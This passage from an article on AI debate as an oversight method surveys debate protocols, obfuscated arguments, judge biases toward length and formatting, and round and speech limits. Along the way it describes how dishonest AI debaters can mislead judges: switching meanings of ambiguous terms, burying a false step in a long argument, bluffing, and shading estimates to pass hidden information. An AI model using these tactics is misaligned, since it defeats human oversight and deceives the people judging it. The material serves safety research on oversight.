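Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. Debate did about as well as picking one of the two original answers at random. It did worse than double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, so rebuttals apparently hurt more than they helped with judges this weak.

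But the judges did almost nothing to resolve disagreements. The models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Since overall accuracy was only 62%, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in over a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". An overseer who always took the better model's original answer would have been right slightly more often overall, but would have needed to know which model was better.

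A simple formula shows when agreement helps. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the models agree, *r* the share of those agreements that are right, and *q* the judge's chance of choosing correctly when the models still disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, accuracy is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

In debate, the models never agree, so accuracy is *q*. With *a* close to 1, accuracy under disagreement resolution is close to *r*. Disagreement resolution therefore beats debate when the models' agreements are right more often than the judge would be after hearing them argue. A better judge raises *q* but has little effect on *r*. In a comparison that added GPT-4 as a stronger judge, disagreement resolution was 6.3 percentage points ahead of debate with the weakest judges but about three points behind with the stronger ones.

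The models' behavior also shows that a concession can be weak evidence of which answer is right. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in 86% of its decisions. Claude did so less often, but it switched from right to wrong (25% of its decisions) more often than from wrong to right (21%). A judge who took Claude's switch as proof that its new answer was right would have been wrong more than half the time.

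Jiang and colleagues did not train their models, and they assumed the models were trying to be accurate. If models were rewarded based on the verdict of a judge who accepts almost any agreement, they would learn to agree whether or not they were right. Disagreement resolution is therefore better suited to settling a single question with a very weak judge than to training.

In training, AI debaters should label each of their opponent's claims as accepted, disputed or not examined, replacing the rule that an unanswered claim is true. The labels take few words, so they fit even in a short speech. The judge can treat accepted claims as agreed, give unexamined claims no extra weight for going unanswered, and decide the debate on a disputed claim that matters to the conclusion. To discourage debaters from disputing everything, the overseer can sometimes pick a disputed claim at random, hold a short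 debate on it and penalize the loser. The overseer should also check some of the accepted claims, especially when the debaters are copies of one model.

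## Arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot find

Every rule for unanswered claims depends on the opponent being able to point out what is wrong with a claim. An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. A judge who accepts every unrefuted claim will accept such an argument, even when both debaters know that its conclusion is false.

Beth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of one of OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, which was about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. According to Barnes and colleagues, Barnes was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply a higher pressure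 in one of the pipes, which would make its water squirt farther. Arguing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

Under the team's rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. The honest side still had the short, persuasive perpetual motion argument, but to rely on it, the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which recursion is meant to avoid.

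### One false step among a thousand

In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano gave an example where he can't. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has found. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is, and divides her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere. But if he could reliably say which part was false each time she divided her claim, he could factor the number.

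Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would make a real debate fail, because Bob could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

Their general recipe works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. She then divides both assertions in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false. If Bob picks a claim at random, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

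Bob can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two for their physics questions, and each already had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

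A reader suggested that Bob could argue that Alice's whole approach was suspicious. Barnes replied that an expert's suspicion may come only from having solved many similar problems, which makes it hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

The concession rule from competitive debate would count all 1,024 claims as true, and the single-flaw rule from the original proposal doesn't help because Bob can't find a flaw to show. The judge also can't reject every long argument whose opponent insists it contains an error, because that would defeat sound arguments just as easily. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if a random search would probably expose a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because only many errors together could overturn it.

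### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, introduced the protocol without recursion mentioned earlier, which avoids obfuscation. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, or lets the argument pass.
3. If Bob named a step, the judge checks only that step, and the result decides the debate. Otherwise Alice's answer stands.

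Bob's silence therefore counts fully in Alice's favour. This is safe because Bob can read every step and, by assumption, can predict what a person would say about it. The honest side can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge answers a constant number of questions, however long the argument is.

People disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. In one example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because it estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

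This version also requires that the final answer not change much when human opinion changes slightly. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K* times that amount. The number of questions grows with *K*², and a constant number can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. That number comes from a proof about how the required work grows, so a practical version might need far fewer.

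An estimate that Bob leaves unchallenged may also be slightly wrong. He wins a challenge only if Alice's estimate is off by more than a set margin, so she can shade each one slightly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can use this freedom to convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the total amount of information can grow with the number of rounds, even when the verdict is correct.

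The main limitation is the length of the written argument. An AI may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than it would need to explain the solution to a person. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 to explain. A full explanation would take a million steps. With recursion, she could write her 1,000 steps and explain only the one Bob chooses, for a total of 2,000.

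*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this saving disappears. Alice can now fill her 1,000 steps with answers to questions that are too hard for either debater, and one of those answers is wrong. Bob can't tell which one, so he has to ask for all 1,000 explanations.

The same article considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. He knows the answer, so he can expose a bluff. But for some problems, making up an instance with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A reader pointed out that Alice could also admit that she can't answer the new question, and Bob would then have to show that the original was just as hard.

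### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* brings recursion back but no longer asks Bob to find the error. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of the subclaims for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

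Each round before the last checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave for the claim they are meant to support. Alice gains points in proportion to his error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets it wrong. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob now wins. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, and she has almost nothing to gain. An uncontested claim therefore gets only as much credit as the probability Bob assigns to it.

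The disadvantage falls on honest arguments that need every step to be right. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of them true and necessary. Bob can call each step 99% likely and be off by only one percentage point each time. Yet his estimates are compatible with the argument being certainly wrong, because each step would also be 99% likely if exactly one were false and it was equally likely to be any of them.

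*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. If an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, *ρ* is 100. A correct argument may lose if it is too unstable, but instability doesn't help a false argument win.

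An honest Alice can expect a positive reward whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable enough. For any dishonest Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so *q* has to stay small.

The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions and may fail on any particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so in training he should get several updates for each of hers. At least one attempt to train language models under this protocol failed, apparently because ordinary training methods did not produce the behavior the theory predicts.

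The 2025 preprint also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Barnes had praised the technical work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

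### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob objects that a few errors could overturn the conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that one, so he never has to know which subclaim is false.

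In their example, Alice defends a claim that is true only if a majority of the published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and she says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must have misreported at least 17, about a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a misreported paper.

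If a debater cites only 50 papers, misreporting one could change the outcome, and a random check might catch it only 2% of the time. The table shows how the chance of catching her changes with the number of papers she cites. Sensitivity is one divided by that chance.

| Papers cited, out of 99 | Fewest misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one check catches her | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
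| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice has to cite at least 66 papers. If the true number is 50, she loses even though her claim is correct.

For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates the sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. In the example with 66 papers, each cited paper has a weight of 1/17, so the sum is about 3.9.

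Suppose the conclusion also depends on one indispensable premise, such as that the papers measured the right thing. That premise gets a weight of 1, which raises the sensitivity to about 4.9, and Bob checks it about a fifth of the time. Each further indispensable premise adds another 1 to the sensitivity, so an argument can include a few of them but not a hundred.

Showing that a paper supports the claim may take a separate argument with 99 further pieces of evidence, each of which may need 99 more. This gives a debate of depth 3, with 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, a false answer leads Bob to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. A person checks only the claim Bob reaches. After 191 independent runs, the chance of catching Alice at least once is at least 95%. If her argument instead needed all 99 subclaims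 at every level, the chance per run could be as low as one in 970,299, and reaching 95% could take about 2.9 million runs.

The guarantee holds for every individual question. An honest Alice who can answer all the subclaims and keep within the limit wins whatever Bob does. Whatever Alice does, Bob's procedure catches a false answer with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*) per run, where *d* is the depth. Because neither has to adapt to the other's strategy, Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable than with prover-estimator debate.

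Bob has little left to argue about, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does without him. If a conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it, a single AI can prove it to a judge who spot-checks a few of those judgements. This method needs a full specification of the computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues' method lets Alice build her argument as she goes and makes checks more efficient. When Bob picks from the 66 papers that Alice cites, he finds a misreported one 26% of the time, compared with 17% if he picked from all 99.

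### What better rules cannot change

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the overseer wants the right verdict with probability 1 − *ε*, Bob and the judge must together consult at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d* human judgements, including any that Bob predicts for himself. This is true even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see the whole argument. For *ρ* = 4, *d* = 3 and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 judgements, compared with 191 in the protocol. If Alice needs all 99 subclaims at every level, the minimum rises to more than 870,000.

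No speaking order, speech length or concession rule can avoid this bound while its assumptions hold. Making the judge read less doesn't help either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about a computation with a million elementary operations by reading at most 23 bits of the transcript. Doubly-efficient debate likewise needs very few human answers, but only because Bob has already examined every step.

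The bound treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask them about it. It also assumes that every claim at the bottom poses a different question. Real questions often overlap, and the answer to one can help predict the answers to others. Chen and colleagues show that if all the answers follow a certain simple kind of mathematical formula, a single query is enough, even for a fragile argument, but nobody has shown that human judgement has a structure like this.

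### Asking for robustness before crediting silence

Under the tournament rule, the judge considers whether an opponent answered a claim. In AI debate, the judge should first ask how many of the claimant's statements would have to be false to overturn the conclusion. If a few would be enough, the judge should give no weight to the opponent's silence. If it would take many, the overseer can check some at random and credit the argument if the checks succeed. Before the opponent speaks, the claimant should have to show that overturning the conclusion would take many false statements.

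The rule suits conclusions that combine many pieces of evidence, such as a review of medical trials, but works poorly for proofs and computer programs, because one wrong step can invalidate them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having software check the mathematical parts of such work while the debaters argue about the rest. If no software can do the checking and the argument is short enough, the claimant can write it out in full, as in doubly-efficient debate.

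Both debaters also need to agree on how the subclaims support the conclusion. In the example of the 99 papers, the argument depends on which papers are on the list. Alice could report every paper on it correctly and still mislead the judge by leaving out 40 that disagree with her. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify this part of the argument, which may be optimistic for a literature review.

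The protocol also assumes that the final human check is always right. Suppose the person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. Over 191 runs, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of at least one wrong rejection, so the overseer would have to count failures rather than reject her answer after the first one. If the person also misses 1% of false claims and the mistakes are independent, it would take about 900 runs to be 95% reliable in both directions. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but not with a misconception that most people share.

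Some knowledge won't fit any of these protocols. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% confident in a diagnosis but unable to break the reasons into claims a layperson could check, and much of what an AI has learned may be similar. An honest debater in this position will either lose or have to invent an argument that isn't the real reason for its belief. When a claimant can't show that its argument is robust and nobody can check every step, the overseer should treat the debate as undecided.

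## Limiting the length and number of speeches

Debaters need space to show that an argument is robust or to explain where it fails. Tournaments limit that space with a clock, which simultaneously restricts how much a debater can say in one speech, how often each side speaks, how long the teams prepare, and how much the judge has to take in. The designer of an AI debate can set each of these limits separately.

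| Limit | High-school policy debate | WUDC | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a speech | 8 minutes, or 5 for a rebuttal | 7 minutes | Words or tokens the judge sees |
| Number of speeches | 8 | 8 | Turns |
| Preparation | A season of research, plus 8 minutes per team during the debate | 15 minutes | Private reasoning before each turn |
| Judge's attention | One hearing | One hearing | How much the judge reads and how long it reasons |

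Private reasoning uses computation but none of the judge's time, whereas a long speech uses both. Extra turns also add delay, because each debater has to wait for the other.

### Talking faster

Experienced policy debaters respond to time limits by talking very fast, which they call spreading. At about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the pace of conversation, an eight-minute speech contains 2,400 words. Spreading helps because the concession rule treats unanswered claims as conceded. If a claim takes 30 words and an answer takes 60, an eight-minute speech can make 80 claims, but a five-minute reply at the same speed can answer only 25.

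| Speed of the speech | Speed of the reply | Claims made | Claims answered | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words a minute | 150 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 300 | 150 | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| 150 | 300 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 300 | 300 | 80 | 25 | 55 |

Each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. When both speed up, almost twice as many claims go unanswered as when neither does.

Judges may not follow everything in a fast speech. In a 1969 review of experiments with sped-up recordings, the psychologists Emerson Foulke and Thomas Sticht concluded that comprehension falls slowly up to about 275 words a minute and quickly beyond that. Policy debate judges have practice, take detailed notes and can often read the quoted evidence themselves, so they probably cope better than the listeners in those experiments.

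The World Universities Debating Championships manual removes most of the incentive to cram in arguments or run over time. Judges give no credit for the number of arguments, and an argument delivered too fast to understand cannot persuade them. After seven minutes, a speaker has about 15 seconds to wrap up, and judges ignore any new point made in that time. They ignore everything after 7 minutes 15 seconds, although the chair does not order the speaker to sit down until eight minutes.

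An AI debater can't fit in more arguments by talking faster, but it can fit more into a word limit by using abbreviations, symbols and half-explained technical terms. To discourage this, the designer can tell the judge to give no credit for any point the judge can't restate in its own words.

Designers also need a rule for speeches that run over. Kenton and colleagues deducted points in proportion to the excess, which deters running over only if the deduction is larger than the reward gained from the extra words. They ran the judge eight times on each debate, and the critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the proposer, so each verdict was worth 0.125 points. If 50 extra words would win the critic one more verdict, the critic would gain by running over whenever the deduction was less than 0.0025 points a word. Cutting speeches off at the limit is closest to the WUDC rule and doesn't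 require designers to choose the size of a deduction.

### Judges that favour longer answers

Length limits matter more when the judge prefers long answers regardless of their content. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five AI judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge would have called a tie. Soumik scored each judge by taking the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer and subtracting the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

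| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was missing its ending. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the two that did not favour padding could detect when length was useful.

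Results from other tests also differ on whether models favor longer or shorter answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every audio model it tested preferred the longer of two spoken answers with equal ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, which score answers during training, on school mathematics problems. Four picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. One of these four picked it 81% of the time when it was the concise one and 56% when it was the longer one. The fifth model had the opposite bias, picking the correct solution 50% of the time when it was the concise one and 84% when it was the longer one.

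A designer should therefore test the judge they plan to use by padding one side's speeches without adding content and checking whether the verdicts change, and repeat the test whenever the judge changes. If two debaters defend rival answers under the same word limit, both can use all their words, so the bias toward longer speeches largely cancels out. It does not cancel out in a proposer-critic debate, where the two speeches have different purposes. That may be why the critic did so well in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a limit.

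Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Four of Soumik's five AI judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content, and for every judge except Llama this bias was larger than the bias about length. Removing the formatting before the judge reads a speech takes almost no effort and doesn't cut any of the debater's words.

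The limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the proposer's solution. In a separate run without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format, then fell quickly. They suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the numbering and the limits. Limiting critiques and rebuttals seems safer than limiting the solution.

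### An iceberg in 250 characters

The 250-character limit in the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues left room for only about 40 words. Dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity this caused.

One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean two things here:

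- If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.
- If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill over, because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline.

The argument fails on either reading of "the iceberg", but the dishonest debater could avoid defeat by switching between them. The debater used the term to mean the ice when the opponent denied that displacement increased, and to mean the ice plus the air when the opponent denied that the water would spill over.

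Barnes and colleagues drafted a reply that exposes the switch, but it takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance, and such replies did not work reliably in practice. Other words in the same debate were also ambiguous. "Displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and "weight" had two reasonable meanings.

The judge can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 40 words will be ambiguous too. Giving the judge more time didn't solve the problem of evasive debaters either. In earlier debates with no fixed structure and statements of up to 350 characters, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably find the right answer.

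Ambiguity can also stop a recursive debate from locating an error. Suppose Alice claims that a long calculation ends in a certain result and describes its state at the halfway point. If she is wrong and the description is exact, Bob can say which half contains the error. But if the full state is too long for the judge to read, she can give only a summary, which fits many states. Some of these states follow from the first half and others lead to her result, but none does both. Whichever half Bob challenges, Alice can say she meant a state that makes that half correct.

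A higher limit would have helped with the iceberg, but concepts that take a page to explain would still cause the same problem. Barnes and colleagues let debaters save space by numbering a piece of text and later referring to it by its number. A designer could also exclude definitions from the word limit and have the judge read a definition only if the debaters disagree about what the term means.

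### Trading rounds for longer speeches

When Alice and Bob debate the number of primes below a billion, they need about thirty rounds because each round halves the range in dispute. With a limit of ten rounds, they would still disagree about a range of almost a million numbers, which the judge cannot check by hand. Alice could instead divide the range into 1,000 parts each round and finish in three rounds, but she would have to state 3,000 counts instead of 60, and the judge or some software would have to check that each set of 1,000 adds up.

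Longer speeches can't always make up for having fewer rounds. To reach PSPACE, Irving and colleagues needed the number of turns to grow with the size of the question. With a fixed number of turns, debate can settle only problems up to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes that begins with NP and adds a "there is" or a "for every" at each level. Most specialists believe no fixed level contains all of PSPACE.

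The number of rounds determines what perfect debaters could settle, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a real debater may have a winning strategy and never find it. They model debaters who don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge and have to learn from its verdicts. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge start giving them after a small, fixed number of mistakes. Extra rounds would therefore not guarantee better training, even with a judge who never errs.

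A debate can have more rounds without giving the judge more to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this with two ways of debating the same calculation. Suppose the calculation has a million simple steps arranged in 1,000 layers, and each step combines two earlier results.

| Method | What the debaters write | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | They trace the disputed result back one layer per turn | About 1,000 one-bit moves and one bit of the input |
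| Writing everything out | Alice writes all million results and Bob names one wrong step | 20 bits to locate the step and 3 to check it |

The second method uses only two speeches, but one of them has a million entries. A limit on speech length would rule out this method without helping the judge, who skips nearly all of that speech.

Harder questions still need many rounds, but the judge need not read those either. At the end, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, Bob points to an error in it, and the judge checks only that step. This works only if both debaters know exactly how the judge calculates, which they don't when the judge is a person or a language model. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

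### What another round adds

Michael and colleagues limited each turn to 750 characters. To discourage judges from prolonging the debate, they also subtracted 0.05 per extra round from the judge's score, which was otherwise the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer.

Suppose a judge is 80% confident. If another round would leave them either 90% or 60% confident, it should improve their score by about 0.09 on average, which is enough to justify the round. If it would leave them at 85% or 75%, the expected gain is only about 0.01, and they should stop.

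Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and each round added about 0.09 points to the judge's score. In human consultancies, and whenever GPT-4 argued, each round added 0.01 points or less. The average judge in those settings would have scored higher by declaring both answers equally likely at the start and ending the session there.

However, some judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they had ended the debate immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases, or rewarding accuracy more. They penalized only the judges for extra rounds, because a debater who expected to lose would otherwise have a reason to lose quickly.

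Untrained AI debaters seem to gain little from later rounds. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI models debated safety assessments before a judge gave a verdict. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with the reference labels, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Rounds | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
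| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first round. The slight decline after the third may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a fourth or fifth round helps.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the effect of rebuttals in proposer-critic debates on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge read the whole exchange in one version and only the proposed solution and the critic's opening in the other. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, the verdicts were the same in both versions 94% to 99% of the time, and judges were about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones without the rebuttals as with them. For the other two pairs, debate did not help with or without rebuttals.

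An overseer who wants a verdict on one answer can therefore often skip rebuttals. The experiment did not test whether to include them in training. Its critics had not been trained with rewards for misleading the judge, so a rebuttal had less to correct. Expecting a reply may also change what a critic says in its opening speech. If the critic learns that the proposer will expose invented quotations, it may invent fewer of them, which helps the judge even if the judge never reads the rebuttal. Comparing verdicts with and without the later speeches would miss this effect. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal helped when the judge was too weak to detect the critic's bluffs and made no difference when the judge was stronger. It makes sense to include a rebuttal in training unless a trial shows that the judge does not need it.

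### When debaters would rather stay silent

The rule for ending a debate can also affect whether anyone argues at all. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008) studied this in *Rules of Debate* with a mathematical model and an experiment on 165 people, nearly all undergraduates.

Each group of three participants had two speakers and a listener. The listener had to choose a number from 0 to 10. One speaker wanted 0 and the other wanted 10. The listener's best number was equally likely to be 0 or 10, and nobody knew which. Each speaker could make an argument for their number or stay silent. If the argument matched the listener's best number, the listener learned that number. In the main version, if the argument did not match, the listener learned only that an argument had failed, not which speaker had made it.

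Everyone earned 100 points minus the square of the distance between their own number and the listener's choice. A listener who knows nothing should choose 5, which gives all three people 75 points. If the listener learns their own number and chooses it, one speaker gets 100 points and the other gets none, an average of 50. Both speakers would therefore prefer the listener to learn nothing.

When they speak simultaneously, however, each has a reason to argue. The table shows a speaker's average points.

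| | The other argues | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Argue | 50 | 87.5 |
| Stay silent | 37.5 | 75 |

Arguing is better in both columns, so both speakers argue and the listener learns the answer. In an open-ended debate, which continues until neither speaker wants to add anything, the other speaker will reply to an argument that fails to persuade. A speaker who argues first can then expect only 50 points, compared with 75 if both stay silent, so neither argues.

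The participants' behavior moved in the predicted direction. Speakers argued 67% of the time when they spoke simultaneously. In open-ended debates, the first speaker argued 51% of the time in the first five of 20 games and 20% in the last five. In the last five games, listeners learned what they needed in 43% of open-ended debates and 66% of simultaneous ones, even though the open-ended format gave speakers more chances to inform them. In another version, the listener knew whose argument had failed, so even a failed argument revealed the answer, and speakers argued about a third of the time in both formats.

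Two debaters can't both gain from leaving the judge uninformed if their rewards always add up to the same total, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Michael and colleagues instead scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Under this rule, the two scores add up to −2 if the judge stays at 50%, but to −2.64 if the judge moves to 80% for one side. An honest debater who expects to win still has a reason to argue, but two debaters who are equally unsure what will persuade the judge would both rather leave the judge undecided. A designer who lets debaters decide when to stop should keep the total constant.

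### Private reasoning as preparation

WUDC bans most electronic devices and outside help during preparation, so the debate tests what a team's two speakers can do by themselves. An overseer of an AI debate has no reason to make preparation difficult, because a critic that has no time to find the flaw in a solution can only guess or bluff.

Kenton and colleagues let both players reason privately before each speech and showed the judge and the opponent only the finished text. Their critic could check a solution at length and report the result in 100 words. Reasoning also gives a dishonest debater time to prepare a better lie, so the two sides should have equal reasoning budgets, large enough for the critic to work through the whole solution. The 768-token cap in the experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues may have been too low for this, which could partly explain why their critic relied on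 harsh language instead of finding errors.

The judge needs time to reason too, and a drop in the length of its written reasoning can be an early warning that it is judging less carefully. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the proposer learned to persuade it, and the judge's checks became more superficial. An overseer who sees this should suspect the verdicts, even without an answer key to test them against.

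## Cross-examination, consistency and evidence checks

A debater with time to prepare each speech can change its position from one speech to the next. In the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, dishonest debaters avoided losing by switching between two meanings of "the iceberg". Tournaments make such shifts harder by letting opponents ask questions and giving little credit to a team that contradicts its own side. They also punish debaters who misuse evidence. AI debate can be stricter than tournaments, because an opponent can question a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, and software can compare every quotation with its source.

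### Questions and contradictions in tournaments

In high-school policy debate, cross-examination takes up 12 of the 64 minutes of speaking time. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, each debater must question once and answer once. Public Forum instead uses a "crossfire", in which two opponents share three minutes. The one who spoke first asks the first question, and after that either may ask or answer.

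British Parliamentary debating has only points of information, which the speaker can refuse. Under the 2015 edition of the World Universities Debating Championships manual, each speaker should accept at least one, and ideally two. The opponent can't ask a follow-up question unless the speaker accepts another point.

If a speaker is offered a reasonable number of points and refuses them all, judges treat this as a severe failure to engage and become less confident that the speaker's arguments would have survived an attack. But according to the manual, judges should not treat refusing every point as being as bad as taking a very damaging one, because that would credit opponents with arguments they never made.

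The manual also discourages "knifing", or contradicting one's own side. Suppose Opening Government argues that a sugar tax would make people eat less sugar, and Closing Government then says that people would eat as much as before but the tax would pay for hospitals. Closing Government should get little or no credit for this argument, though it doesn't automatically lose. It could have avoided this by saying that even if people didn't eat less sugar, the tax would still pay for hospitals.

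A consistency rule for AI debaters should allow "even if" arguments and let a debater openly withdraw a claim. Otherwise, a debater that notices its own mistake will do better by defending it.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Asking an opponent a direct question often achieved little in the early, unstructured debates run by Barnes and colleagues. In one of them, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and then asking another question. Judges struggled to track which questions the debaters had answered.

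Even a direct answer may be of little use if the debater can fit it to what has happened since. Barnes and colleagues therefore proposed questioning a copy of the debater that knows nothing of later events:

1. Alice makes a claim, and the debate continues.
2. Bob picks the claim and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of Alice, as she was just after making the claim, answers in at most 200 characters.
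4. Bob can put the same question to more copies, perhaps ten in all. The copies can't communicate with each other.
5. Bob can show the judge the question and one of the answers in place of an argument.

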